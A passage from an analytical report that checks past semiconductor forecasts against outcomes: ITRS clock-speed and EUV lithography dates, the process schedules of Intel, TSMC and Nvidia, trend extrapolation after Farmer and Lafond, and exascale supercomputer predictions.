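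Lower voltages alone wouldn't have rescued the forecast. The rows of the 2001 tables are hard to reconcile even if every one of them is taken at face value. Between 2001 and 2016 frequency was to rise by a factor of 17 and the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size by a factor of 32, while the length of the features fell to 0.17 of its starting value and voltage to 0.36. If capacitance per transistor falls in line with length, the change in power is

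17 × 32 × 0.17 × 0.36² ≈ 12

The same edition allowed the power of a high-performance chip to rise from 130 to 288 watts, a factor of 2.2. The forecasts are consistent only if the share of transistors that switch in each cycle falls to about a fifth. This estimate is rough, but the design group reached a similar one in 2005, when it warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits nearly fourfold by 2020.

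Kahng, a chip design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, lists both maximum clock frequency and total chip power among the parameters that the design group set for the whole roadmap. A failure by separate committees to compare their numbers therefore can't fully explain the conflict.

### The 2007 correction

The 2007 ITRS lowered the clock frequency for that year from the 6.7 GHz forecast in 2001 to 4.7 GHz, and reduced later growth to about 8 percent a year. It forecast 9.2 GHz for 2016, less than a third of the 2001 forecast for that year, and 14.3 GHz for 2022. A footnote explains that transistors would still get 17 percent faster each year, but processors would use only part of that speed to stay within about 200 watts.

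The correction also changed the official explanation. The 2005 edition had given four reasons why clock frequency could not keep doubling. One was that the limits of affordable cooling discouraged very long pipelines, so heat counted only as an argument against reducing n. In 2007 the ITRS added the limit on total power, which also stops designers from using faster transistors. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) repeats the new explanation and reports that the power of modern processors had levelled off at around 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling. This figure probably differs from 200 watts because of the type of chip, since the 2007 tables allow 198 watts for most high-performance processors and 104 to 151 watts for cheaper ones.

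Even the corrected forecast was too high. It predicted 5.9 GHz for 2010, when IBM's mainframe ran at 5.2 GHz and a fast desktop processor at 3.6 GHz. By 2016 the forecast was nearly twice the mainframe's speed, and in 2022 the fastest desktop processors reached about 5.8 GHz in boost, two-fifths of the forecast. To keep power flat while clock speed rose by a factor of 1.25 per generation, the design group had assumed that switching activity per unit area would fall 15 percent each generation, along with other savings. The 2009 ITRS calls these assumptions "actually conservative". Designers did find ways to save power, but they seem to have used most of the savings to add processor cores instead of raising clock speed. In 2011 the committee reduced the forecast growth rate again, to about 4 percent a year, though it also changed what it measured.

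### Failed forecast or ambitious target?

The clock figures can be defended as targets rather than predictions. The ITRS warned readers not to assume that the industry would reach every number, and other working groups used the clock frequency as a requirement for transistors, wiring and test equipment. A research planner may reasonably prefer a figure that is probably too high, because a factory that isn't ready for a faster chip can cost more than unnecessary research.

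Predictions that the industry would fall short had also often been wrong. The ITRS committee noted in the Japanese version of its 1999 edition, *国際半導体技術ロードマップ 1999 年版* (1999), that leading manufacturers often reached the roadmap's figures early because competition was so strong. Engineers had found a way around earlier limits, so a known obstacle was weak evidence that progress would stop.

The experts also knew about the danger. Intel (2001) listed "bucking the power trend associated with increasing clock frequencies" among the challenges of designing the Pentium 4. Gargini, discussing the 1999 tables in Semiconductor Digest, saw no limits for the next five years but "formidable obstacles" to the classical way of shrinking transistors after that. Desktop clock speeds stalled almost exactly five years later. The experts had a good idea of when trouble would come, but the table still showed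 clock frequency rising throughout that period.

The wording of the roadmaps makes it hard to accept fully the defence that the clock figures were only targets. The foreword to the 2001 ITRS describes the document as one that "predicts the main trends", and the 2005 edition presents its processor model as a basis for extrapolation. A 2007 footnote is even stronger evidence against the defence, because in it the committee kept the 17 percent target for transistor speed but cut the clock figure to reflect "recent on-chip frequency slowing trends", as one would revise a failed forecast. The clock figures seem best described as a failed forecast that stayed in the roadmaps for several years because it also served as a target.

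Using one number for both purposes may have made the problem worse. The 2005 ITRS acknowledges that engineers had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistors, and that this led to specifications with large leakage currents and extremely thin gate insulation. The roadmap therefore specified transistors that were fast enough to meet the clock forecast but leaked so much that a processor couldn't practically run them at full speed.

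Readers outside the industry had even less reason to treat the figures as aspirations. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart for Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), takes its data for 1976 to 1999 from a study of computer prices and for 2001 to 2016 from the 2002 update of the ITRS. It plots more than a decade of forecasts as a continuation of the observed speeds.

### From transistors to performance

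Nvidia's P100 came close to the 2001 edition's density forecast for 2016, but its boost clock is only about 1.5 GHz, roughly a twentieth of the forecast speed. Graphics processors are designed to run at low clock speeds, so IBM's mainframe is a fairer test, and it reached about a sixth of the forecast. A roadmap can therefore be right about a component and badly wrong about the performance people expect from chips built with it.

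Density depends mainly on finer lines and tighter layouts, while clock frequency also depends on voltage, leakage, cooling and pipeline design, all of which draw on the same power budget. Multiplying separate forecasts hides this shared limit, because each may be achievable only if the others are not.

Clock frequency is also only one part of performance. The ITRS calculates processing power as clock frequency multiplied by the number of instructions completed per cycle, and by 2005 the design group expected more of the gains to come from putting several processor cores on a chip. Two cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage can do the same work as one core, if the work divides evenly, with a quarter of the switching power:

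2 × ½ × (½)² = ¼

If the voltage can't fall, the formula becomes 2 × ½ = 1, and the saving disappears. The voltage floor therefore limits parallel designs too, but less severely, because many slower cores can still do more useful work per watt than one very fast core with a long pipeline.

A missed clock speed forecast doesn't necessarily mean an equal delay in computing power. AI processors, for example, gained most of their performance from parallel arithmetic and other design changes. But software that has to execute one step after another gained much less from extra cores, so lower-than-forecast clock speeds did limit its performance. Forecasters of computing power need to specify the type of work as well as the chip, and check that the frequency, voltage and number of active transistors they assume would together stay within the chip's power limit.

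## How accurate were the dates for new tools and new manufacturing processes?

Forecasts of new tools and materials were much less accurate than forecasts of feature size. EUV lithography arrived nine years after the date implied by the 2001 ITRS, and the industry never adopted the larger wafers that were forecast for 2013. Companies usually predicted the dates of their own processes more accurately, although Intel's 10 nm process was four years late.

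### EUV lithography

The ITRS lithography group estimated the node at which optical lithography, which uses lenses and longer wavelengths, would stop being good enough. The year attached to that node shows when the experts thought factories would need a replacement. The group listed EUV as one of the candidates, but the ITRS did not commit to a year for it, and the 2001 edition warned that listing a candidate was not an endorsement.

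The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) projected that optical lithography would last through the 65 nm node and fail at 45 nm. The 2003 and 2005 editions extended it through 45 nm, and the 2007 edition extended it through 32 nm. The years below come from each edition's DRAM schedule.

| Edition | Last node for optical lithography | Next node | Year of next node | Date error for EUV |
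|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 65 nm | 45 nm | 2010 | +9 |
| 2003 | 45 nm | 32 nm | 2013 | +6 |
| 2005 | 45 nm | 32 nm | 2013 | +6 |
| 2007 | 32 nm | 22 nm | 2016 | +3 |

IEEE's 2020 roadmap dates high-volume manufacturing with EUV to 2019, so the errors are measured from that year. This roughly fits the ITRS rule that two companies must be in production, since Samsung announced production with EUV in October 2018 and TSMC started in the second quarter of 2019.

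The errors would be larger if the forecast were the first node for which EUV was listed as an option. The 2001 edition listed it for the 65 nm node, due in 2007, an error of 12 years. The 2003 edition originally omitted EUV at 45 nm, but an erratum added it, making that edition's error nine years.

In all four editions, the node that would need a new technology was eight to ten years away. Between 2001 and 2007 the expected date slipped by six years, so it was no closer at the end of that period than at the start. Kemp and Wurm (2006) gave a more cautious forecast than the tables did. They called EUV the likely choice from 32 nm half-pitch down to 11 nm, if engineers could solve its technical and commercial problems.

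In 2003, Intel predicted the dates of its new processes much more accurately than the date of EUV, a tool it planned to use to make them. It planned to introduce 65 nm in 2005, 45 nm in 2007 and 32 nm in 2009, with EUV in mass production at 32 nm and perhaps earlier. It introduced all three processes within a few months of the planned dates, but didn't mass-produce chips with EUV until 2023, 14 years late.

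### What held EUV up

Air and glass absorb light of 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections, counting the mask, the remaining share is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

The light source therefore has to be very powerful. The machines make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and this also sprays debris towards the first mirror. The 2003 ITRS listed a cost-effective, high-output source among the main challenges, and the 2007 ITRS gave the required power as more than 180 watts.

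How fast a machine prints depends on this power and on the resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. A resist that needs twice as much light per square centimetre halves the exposure speed. The 2007 specification assumed a resist that needed less than 10 millijoules per square centimetre and still produced smooth lines. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV production machines, demonstrated a 250-watt source in 2017, but it quoted the speed of its machines for a resist needing 20 millijoules. Relative to the 2007 specification, the exposure speed was

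(250/20) / (180/10) ≈ 0.7

Chipmakers started production with EUV machines that were probably slower than the experts had thought necessary ten years earlier. But by the time production started, printing the same patterns without EUV had become much more expensive.

EUV masks were a separate problem. Each is a mirror made of many thin layers, and a tiny defect buried in them can print on every chip. Optical masks have a pellicle, a transparent membrane that keeps dust out of focus, but in 2001 nobody knew of a membrane that would work with EUV. In 2007 the list of unsolved problems still included defects in blank masks, how to protect masks without a pellicle, and how to keep mirrors clean for five years.

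A factory needs machines that run almost continuously, so solving these problems in a laboratory was not enough. SPIE's *Progress report engineers take the EUV lithography challenge* estimated that an EUV machine would take about ten hours to pump down to a vacuum, so opening one for a minor repair could put it out of use for most of a day. The industry also still lacked suppliers who could make vacuum-compatible parts in quantity.

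### How chipmakers managed without it

The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

R = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects), and k₁ depends on the resist, the mask and how well the factory controls the process. The theoretical minimum of k₁ for a single exposure is 0.25.

In 2001, roadmap experts expected chipmakers to reduce the wavelength of the light used in lithography from 193 nm to 157 nm, and then to 13.5 nm with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The 157 nm machines needed calcium fluoride lenses, which suppliers struggled to make in sufficient quality and quantity, and no chipmaker used the machines in production.

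Engineers found that they could put water between the lens and the wafer instead, a method called immersion. It shortens the wavelength of 193 nm light to about 134 nm within the water, and allows an NA of 1.35, compared with about 0.93 in air. With a k₁ of 0.28, the lowest that the ITRS assumed at 45 nm, the limit becomes

R = 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

Experts' view of immersion lithography changed within a year. The 2003 edition mentioned it as a possibility. The 2004 update gave it much more weight but left all node dates unchanged, according to *半導体技術ロードマップ専門委員会 平成16年度報告* (2004), a report from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA. JEITA also acknowledged that the criteria for listing candidate technologies had been unclear, even though the list strongly influenced equipment makers.

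Immersion alone cannot print 32 nm lines because they would need a k₁ of 0.22. Factories got past this limit with multiple patterning. They can split a dense pattern between two masks, each with lines twice as far apart, and print the second set of lines between the first. They can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two lines in place of one. Either method reduces the half-pitch from 40 to 20 nm, and repeating the coating method can halve it again.

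The 2005 edition mentioned splitting a pattern between masks as an option if it proved cheaper than the alternatives. By 2007 this had become a main approach, with its own list of problems. The two exposures have to line up almost perfectly, because misalignment changes the gap between neighbouring lines. Every extra exposure also takes machine time, and lithography already made up 30 to 40 percent of manufacturing costs. Wurm and Neisser of SEMATECH warned that many exposures per layer would make the process enormously complex and mask costs rise exponentially.

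Optical lithography eventually reached half-pitches of 18 to 20 nm, more than three nodes beyond the limit expected in 2001. This explains why forecasts of half-pitch were off by only two years while forecasts of the tool were off by nine. The experts knew the weaknesses of optical lithography but underestimated how many ways it could be extended. EUV, by contrast, needed a source, masks, resists and mirrors that all worked at the same time.

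More recent tool dates may have the same weakness. The lithography team of the IRDS (2021) polls its members for the main options and their timing, so the dates reflect what these specialists expect at the time and can leave out a workaround none of them is considering.

### Wafers, insulators and transistors

The 2001 ITRS forecast that factories would move from wafers 300 mm across to 450 mm in high volume around 2013, 12 years after the previous change of size. The 2003 tables listed 450 mm wafers by 2012. In 2007 the ITRS acknowledged that the industry was several years behind the pace needed for 2012. Intel, Samsung and TSMC still agreed in 2008 to aim for pilot production in 2012, but no factory has ever produced chips in volume on 450 mm wafers, so the 2001 forecast was off by at least 13 years.

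The reason was mainly cost. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, so it would more than halve the cost per chip if every step cost the same per wafer. But lithography machines expose a wafer one small field at a time, so they take longer on a larger one. If lithography is 35 percent of the cost and grows with area, while everything else stays constant, the cost per unit area falls to

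(0.35 × 2.25 + 0.65) / 2.25 ≈ 0.64

The saving is then 36 percent instead of 56 percent, before paying for larger, more expensive machines. Equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly all their products for a handful of customers, and ASML suspended its work on 450 mm wafers in 2013. A forecast based on the interval between earlier changes of wafer size did not account for who would pay for the next one.

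The 2001 edition also gave dates for several changes inside the transistor. Insulators with high permittivity store more charge at the same thickness, so manufacturers could use a thicker layer under the gate and reduce leakage. The ITRS said that low-power chips might need these insulators by around 2005, and that metal gates, which work better with them, would follow in high-performance chips by about 2007. It also said that transistors with more than one gate, including the FinFET (in which the gate wraps around three sides of an upright fin), might enter production by about 2007.

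The 2007 ITRS mentioned nanowires, an early form of the gate-all-around design, as a long-term possibility. The last edition, for 2015, listed gate-all-around transistors as an option from 2019.

| Change | Forecast | First company | Rivals follow | Error for first company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-permittivity insulator | 2005 | 2007 (Intel) | about 2011 | +2 |
| Metal gate | 2007 | 2007 (Intel) | about 2011 | 0 |
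| FinFET or other multiple gate | 2007 | 2012 (Intel) | about 2015 | +5 |
| Gate-all-around | 2019 | 2022 (Samsung) | 2025 (TSMC, Intel) | +3 |

Intel introduced the new insulator and the metal gate together in its 45 nm processors. The forecast was also wrong about the order, because the materials reached fast processors before they reached most low-power chips.

For each of these changes, the first company was about three or four years ahead of its rivals. Under the ITRS's two-company rule, the errors would be much larger, about six years for the insulator and eight for the FinFET. Samsung's 2022 date for gate-all-around transistors refers to the low-volume process that Tom's Hardware described. TSMC and Intel both started volume production in late 2025, so by a strict reading the 2015 forecast was six years too early.

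Samsung's own forecast was only slightly more accurate. In 2017 it planned to begin initial production of gate-all-around transistors in 2020, but it didn't announce the start until 2022.

### Intel's and TSMC's process schedules

Companies know more about their own processes than an industry committee does and have more control over them. The table compares the dates Intel and TSMC announced with the dates when volume production started or, for Intel's newer processes, when the first products appeared.

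| Process | Announced date | Announced in | Actual date | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm | 2015 | 2012 | 2019 | +4 |
| Intel 10 nm | second half of 2017 | 2015 | 2019 | about +2 |
| Intel 7 nm, renamed Intel 4 | 2021 | 2019 | late 2023 | +2 |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | 2021 | late 2023 | 0 |
| Intel 3 | second half of 2023 | 2021 | mid-2024 | about +½ |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | 2021 | cancelled | – |
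| Intel 18A | early 2025 | 2021 | end of 2025 | almost +1 |
| TSMC 7 nm | first half of 2018 | 2016 | April 2018 | 0 |
| TSMC 5 nm | first half of 2020 | 2016 | second quarter of 2020 | 0 |
| TSMC 3 nm | second half of 2022 | 2020 | December 2022 | 0 |
| TSMC 2 nm | 2025 | 2022 | fourth quarter of 2025 | 0 |

Intel attributed the delay of its 10 nm process to poor yields. It had aimed for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process, and without EUV this meant exposing some layers four or more times. Under the resolution formula, a half-pitch of 40 nm in one exposure means a pitch of 80 nm. Double patterning halves that to 40 nm, the tightest pitch in TSMC's 7 nm process. Intel chose 36 nm, which required another round of patterning. It also introduced cobalt wiring and a new position for the contacts, above the transistor, at the same time, so engineers had to separate several possible causes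 of failure.

In July 2021, after a further delay to its 7 nm process, Intel announced a plan it called "five nodes in four years". The first, Intel 7, was an improved and renamed version of its 10 nm process, and it reached customers a few months later. Intel 4 and Intel 3 followed roughly as planned. Intel dropped 20A in September 2024 to concentrate on 18A, which reached its first customers at the end of 2025 and became widely available in January 2026. In early 2022, Intel had moved the date for 18A up to the second half of 2024, and it missed that date by more than a year. Intel delivered four of the five processes in about four and a half years, or three if Intel 7 doesn't count as new.

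TSMC met its dates, but it also scheduled more time between nodes. The interval grew from two years between 7 and 5 nm to more than two and a half between 5 and 3 nm, and to about three between 3 and 2 nm. TSMC's announcements were therefore a better guide than its past pace, since extrapolating the two-year interval from 2020 would have put 2 nm in 2024.

### Nvidia's AI processors

Nvidia designs AI processors that TSMC manufactures. In March 2022 Nvidia announced the H100 for the third quarter of that year, and in September it reported full production. The next generation, Blackwell, was roughly three months late. In May 2024 Nvidia expected to increase production in the quarter ending in October, but low yields forced it to change one of the masks. Production increased in the following quarter, when Blackwell brought in about $11 billion. Some customers waited longer for complete racks.

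In June 2024, Nvidia announced Blackwell Ultra for 2025 and Rubin for 2026. Blackwell Ultra began shipping in mid-2025. Nvidia later narrowed Rubin's date to the second half of 2026, which has almost three months left, so it is too early to judge whether Rubin will reach customers in volume on time.

Nvidia avoids some of the risk by using processes that TSMC has already run for years. Blackwell uses a variant of the 5 nm process that went into production in 2020, and Rubin uses the 3 nm process that followed in 2022. A delay to TSMC's newest process therefore doesn't immediately delay Nvidia's next processor, but a shortage of advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory can.

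### Do short horizons or looser definitions explain the company record?

Companies mostly announce dates two to four years ahead, whereas the ITRS looked 15 years ahead. Shorter horizons seem to help. Intel's 2012 forecast for its 10 nm process was four years off, its 2015 forecast was two years off, and its April 2018 forecast, which moved volume production to 2019, was right. But accuracy also varied between forecasts with similar horizons. At three or four years ahead, TSMC was right about 5 nm, while Intel was four years off on 10 nm. In 2003, Intel planned both its 32 nm process and EUV for six years later, and only the process arrived on time.

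Dates seem less reliable when they depend on more untested parts. TSMC introduced its 7 nm process without EUV, used EUV for a few layers of a later version, and relied on it more heavily at 5 nm. It kept the FinFET transistor through 3 nm and replaced it at 2 nm. Intel changed more at once at 10 nm. This explanation is tentative because there are so few processes to compare, and TSMC may also have announced its dates later in development.

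Loose definitions also helped Intel meet some of its dates. It reported shipping its first 10 nm processors at the end of 2017, which technically met its revised date, but it shipped very few before 2019. Renaming a process had a similar effect. The 2021 plan gave the renamed process, Intel 4, a new date that Intel could meet, two years after the original one.

Whether Nvidia kept to its yearly schedule also depends on what counts as a new generation. In October 2023, Nvidia showed investors a successor to Blackwell planned for 2025, with the placeholder name X100. By June 2024, it planned an improved Blackwell for 2025 instead, and the next design, Rubin, for 2026. If X100 was the processor later named Rubin, as seems likely, Nvidia kept to its yearly schedule but delayed the new design by a year.

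TSMC's record for 7 nm and 5 nm is harder to dismiss, because phones with those chips went on sale about half a year after volume production began. Those dates clearly referred to real production. The evidence for 3 nm is weaker. TSMC announced volume production on 29 December 2022, two days before its deadline, but reported no revenue from the process until the third quarter of 2023. Judged by revenue, 3 nm was at least six months late.

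## Does extrapolating past trends give better dates?

Extrapolating past trends hasn't clearly given better dates than expert judgement, but it does show how large the error is likely to be. Ten-year extrapolations of transistor cost, which has one of the longest records in computing, are typically off by about two years. The method fails when a trend stops, and it can't date anything that has no past trend, such as a new kind of lithography machine.

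### A trend with noise

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. On a logarithmic scale such a decline is a straight line, and the obvious forecast is to extend the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead, in which each year's change is a constant plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

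Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change, and n is the shock, whose typical size is K. The same equation can describe performance, with a positive drift, but the test used costs and prices.

The two models give different forecasts after an unusual year. If costs scatter around a fixed line, they should return to near that line the year after an unusually cheap one. In a random walk, the drop in cost is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value. Farmer and Lafond found the random-walk forecasts more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

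To forecast τ years ahead, they add τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. With m yearly changes on record, the estimated drift is the total change divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values. The expected squared error is

error² = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. They are independent, so their variances add, and after τ years the total is τ times K². The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ, and therefore its variance by τ². A longer record reduces the second term but not the first.

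The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when someone extrapolates ten years of data ten years ahead, half of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the slope. For a ten-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 30 with five yearly changes and 12.7 with 37, so the typical error is about one and a half times as large with the shorter record. K also has to be estimated from the same data, which multiplies the squared error, measured against the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five changes and 1.06 for 37.

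Shocks in real data often persist, so that part of one year's surprise carries over into the next. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a number θ, the share that carries over. The expected squared error becomes

error² = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

For long records and horizons, this is close to the original formula multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Each shock eventually moves the cost by 1 + θ times its own size, but each yearly change includes only part of that movement, so K understates how far the cost can wander. At θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond chose, the squared error is about 1.9 times as large and the typical error is about 38 percent larger.

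### Testing the method on old data

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting. They took a past year, made forecasts using only the data up to that year, and compared them with what happened next. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included transistors, DRAM and solar panels, but also many industrial chemicals, beer and milk. Using five yearly changes for each forecast, they made 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

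Without persistence, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With persistence included (θ = 0.63), its predictions matched the real errors well from three to 20 years ahead and were slightly too low for the first two years. The spread of the individual errors also fitted the prediction. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, but few records are long enough to test this.

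Farmer and Lafond chose the persistence value of 0.63 to fit these same errors, so the match is weaker evidence for their model than it looks. When they estimated persistence directly from the cost records, the average was about 0.25, which fits the errors clearly worse. The correction for persistence may therefore be making up for other faults in the model.

The 8,212 forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because those from overlapping years share most of their data. Long records produce far more forecasts than short ones. By the paper's counting rule, 79 years of US milk data produce about 2,700, while transistors produce 528. But giving each technology equal weight didn't change the results much.

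A more serious problem for anyone using the method is that Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies after looking at each full record. They excluded those without a clear decline in cost, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would last. The test does include some technologies whose progress changed pace, so it covers breaks of ordinary size, but the errors in real use are probably larger than those in the test.

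### Does production predict better than time?

Engineers have long observed that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles, a relationship called an experience curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested experience curves against the simple time trend on 51 of the same technologies. Experience curves gave only slightly better forecasts, even though the test assumed that the forecaster already knew future production.

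Cumulative production adds so little because it usually grows at a steady rate itself. For transistors, its logarithm rose by 0.582 a year, and each unit of that rise went with a fall of 0.849 in the logarithm of cost. Multiplying the two gives

0.582 × (−0.849) ≈ −0.494

The time trend gives −0.498, which is almost the same. Adding up production over many years also smooths out booms and slumps. For DRAM, the growth of cumulative production fluctuated about half as much from year to year as the growth of production. Knowing cumulative production reduced the unexplained noise in transistor costs from 0.240 to 0.226, and in DRAM costs only from 0.383 to 0.380. A forecaster would also have to predict production, and could easily lose this small advantage by doing so.

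The choice matters much more if production stops growing at its old rate. If the growth rate of cumulative transistor production halves, a cost level that the time trend puts ten years away is 20 years away on the experience curve. Because it accounts for production, an experience curve also seems better suited to estimating what a factory subsidy might do. But it can be used that way only if production causes costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. Part of the relationship may instead arise because cheaper chips attract more buyers, which increases production.

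### From cost errors to date errors

Dividing an error in the level by the slope of the trend turns it into years:

date error ≈ level error / |μ|

This is the same conversion as the delay formula for missed densities, with the growth rate already in logarithms. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor has a drift of −0.50, a fall of 39 percent a year, and K is 0.24. The record covers 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast, the corrected formula gives 22.9 in place of 12.7, so

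level error ≈ 0.24 × √22.9 ≈ 1.15

date error ≈ 1.15 / 0.50 ≈ 2.3 years

The table gives the typical date error (one standard deviation) in years. DRAM has a drift of −0.45 and more noise, with a K of 0.38.

| Horizon | Transistor cost, no persistence | Transistor cost, θ = 0.63 | DRAM cost, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 15 years | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

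About a third of outcomes should fall outside these errors, and about one in 20 outside twice these errors. A ten-year forecast of transistor cost therefore has a 95 percent range of roughly plus or minus four and a half years.

A level error of 1.15 on the logarithmic scale means that the cost is wrong by a factor of about three. It amounts to only 2.3 years because costs fall so quickly. One might conclude that fast-moving technologies are easier to date, but they also tend to be noisier. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly

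K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|

The ratio K/|μ|, which determines the date error, is therefore about 0.8 for a technology that improves as fast as computer hardware and about 1.2 for one whose costs fall by 5 percent a year. Transistors had a ratio of 0.48, so their progress was unusually steady for how fast they improved. DRAM's ratio of 0.84 was close to typical.

These are errors in the date when a transistor reaches a given cost, so they don't apply directly to density or to the arrival of a node.

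### The first exaflop supercomputer

An exaflop is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. Forecasters had a good record to work from, because the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993 by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. The fastest machine passed a teraflop (10^12) in 1996 or 1997, depending on the source, and a petaflop (10^15) in 2008.

The earliest exaflop dates were goals. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked a panel of engineers what technologies they would need to build an exaflop machine by 2015. The panel's leader wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that this schedule allowed half the time that the last thousandfold gain had taken. The panel's 2008 study sketched a machine using technology expected by 2015, but the machine would have needed nearly 70 megawatts of power. A December 2009 workshop, which produced the U.S.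 Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, took 2018 as its goal.

Other forecasts extrapolated from past growth in speed. insideHPC's *Exascale by 2018* (2012) calculated that an exaflop would arrive in mid-2019 if speeds kept growing by 87.5 percent a year, as they had between the first gigaflop (10^9) and the first teraflop. According to CIO's *SC2012 Top500 expects exascale computing by 2020*, Jack Dongarra, one of the Top500 list's compilers, used the 12 years from teraflop to petaflop and got about 2020. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, counted ten years from the first teraflop to machines with a peak speed approaching a petaflop, and noted in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) that this trend pointed to about 2017. Dongarra and JASON used almost the same history, but their forecasts differed by about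 three years because they dated its endpoints slightly differently.

The United States passed one exaflop in May 2022 with Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives Frontier's measured speed as 1.102 exaflops.

| Forecast or goal | Made in | Date given | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's question to its panel | 2007 | 2015 | +7 |
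| Energy Department workshop | 2009 | 2018 | +4 |
| Trend at 11 years per thousandfold gain | 2012 | mid-2019 | +3 |
| Trend at 12 years per thousandfold gain | 2012 | about 2020 | +2 |
| Trend at ten years per thousandfold gain | 2013 | about 2017 | +5 |
| JASON's judgement | 2013 | 2019–2023 | within range |
| Straight line through the TOP500 list | 2017 | about 2019 | +3 |

All the trend forecasts were too early because growth had slowed. Going from a petaflop to an exaflop took 14 years, which is growth of about 64 percent a year. Slides by TOP500 (2018) show the same slowdown in the average speed of listed machines, where a thousandfold gain took 11 years at first, then 15, then 20.

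The 2017 forecast shows why the starting point matters. In March of that year, insideHPC's *Moving to Exascale* (2017) extended a straight line through 20 years of data to reach 2019. The fastest machine at the time, China's Sunway TaihuLight, had only a tenth of the necessary speed, so meeting that date would have required a tenfold gain in about two years. A random walk starts from the machine itself. At 78 percent a year, the rate that corresponds to a thousandfold gain in 12 years, the wait would be

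ln(10) / ln(1.78) ≈ 4.0 years

That gives early 2021, and growth of 87.5 percent a year gives late 2020. Either date would still have been too early, but by less than two years instead of three.

A stated range would have made the earlier forecasts more useful too. The typical error of an eight-year forecast made in 2012 comes to about 3.6 years, using Farmer and Lafond's average relation between noise and drift, 19 years of TOP500 data and θ = 0.63. Dongarra's estimate would then have been 2020, give or take three or four years, which easily includes 2022. This is a rough calculation because the relation comes from cost data, and the speed of the single fastest machine may be more erratic than costs.

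JASON's own judgement was the most accurate. It thought that engineers could probably build a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop in six to ten years, within the government's limit of about 20 megawatts. Frontier performs 52.23 billion operations per second for each watt, so one exaflop takes

10^18 / (52.23 × 10^9) ≈ 19 million watts

or 19 megawatts. The experts were right about both the date and the power, though their range was five years wide. They were also forecasting peak speed, which is easier to reach than measured speed. TOP500 lists Frontier's peak as 1.6 exaflops and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022) as 2, so a machine half to two-thirds the size would have been enough. JASON warned as well that such a computer might have too little memory, and move data too slowly, for many of the government's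 applications.

The 2022 date depends on how the milestone is defined. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) reports that engineers were still integrating and testing Frontier when it topped the list, so regular scientific use came later. It also gives a speed of 6.86 exaflops, 6.2 times the standard result, on a mixed-precision test, in which the computer does part of the work with less exact numbers, as AI training usually does. At 64 percent growth a year, a 6.2-fold increase takes nearly four years, which is more than the error of most of the trend forecasts.

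TOP500 calls Frontier the "first true exascale machine", but the list gives dates only for machines that appear on it. China planned an exascale prototype for the end of 2017, then for early 2018, according to insideHPC. If a full exascale machine ran anywhere before May 2022 without entering the list, exascale was reached earlier and the trend forecasts were closer than they seem.

### What experts can add to a trend

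Roadmaps are hard to compare with extrapolation because much of a roadmap is already extrapolation. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps continued the three-year pace of the previous two decades, and their errors of up to three years are about what the random-walk formula would suggest for transistor costs over ten or 12 years. The two-year miss in the ITRS half-pitch forecasts for 2020 is smaller than the typical error for a 15-year forecast in the table, though this may be because half-pitch is steadier than cost. Printing a range next to each date in a roadmap would have made such misses much less surprising.

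Experts should predict better than extrapolation when something is about to break the trend. Past speeds don't reveal a limit that designers haven't reached yet. Extrapolating from 2001, with clock frequency still doubling every two years, would have given about 300 GHz in 2016, ten times the ITRS's failed forecast. Extrapolation also can't account for political decisions, such as the US denial of processors to Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015.

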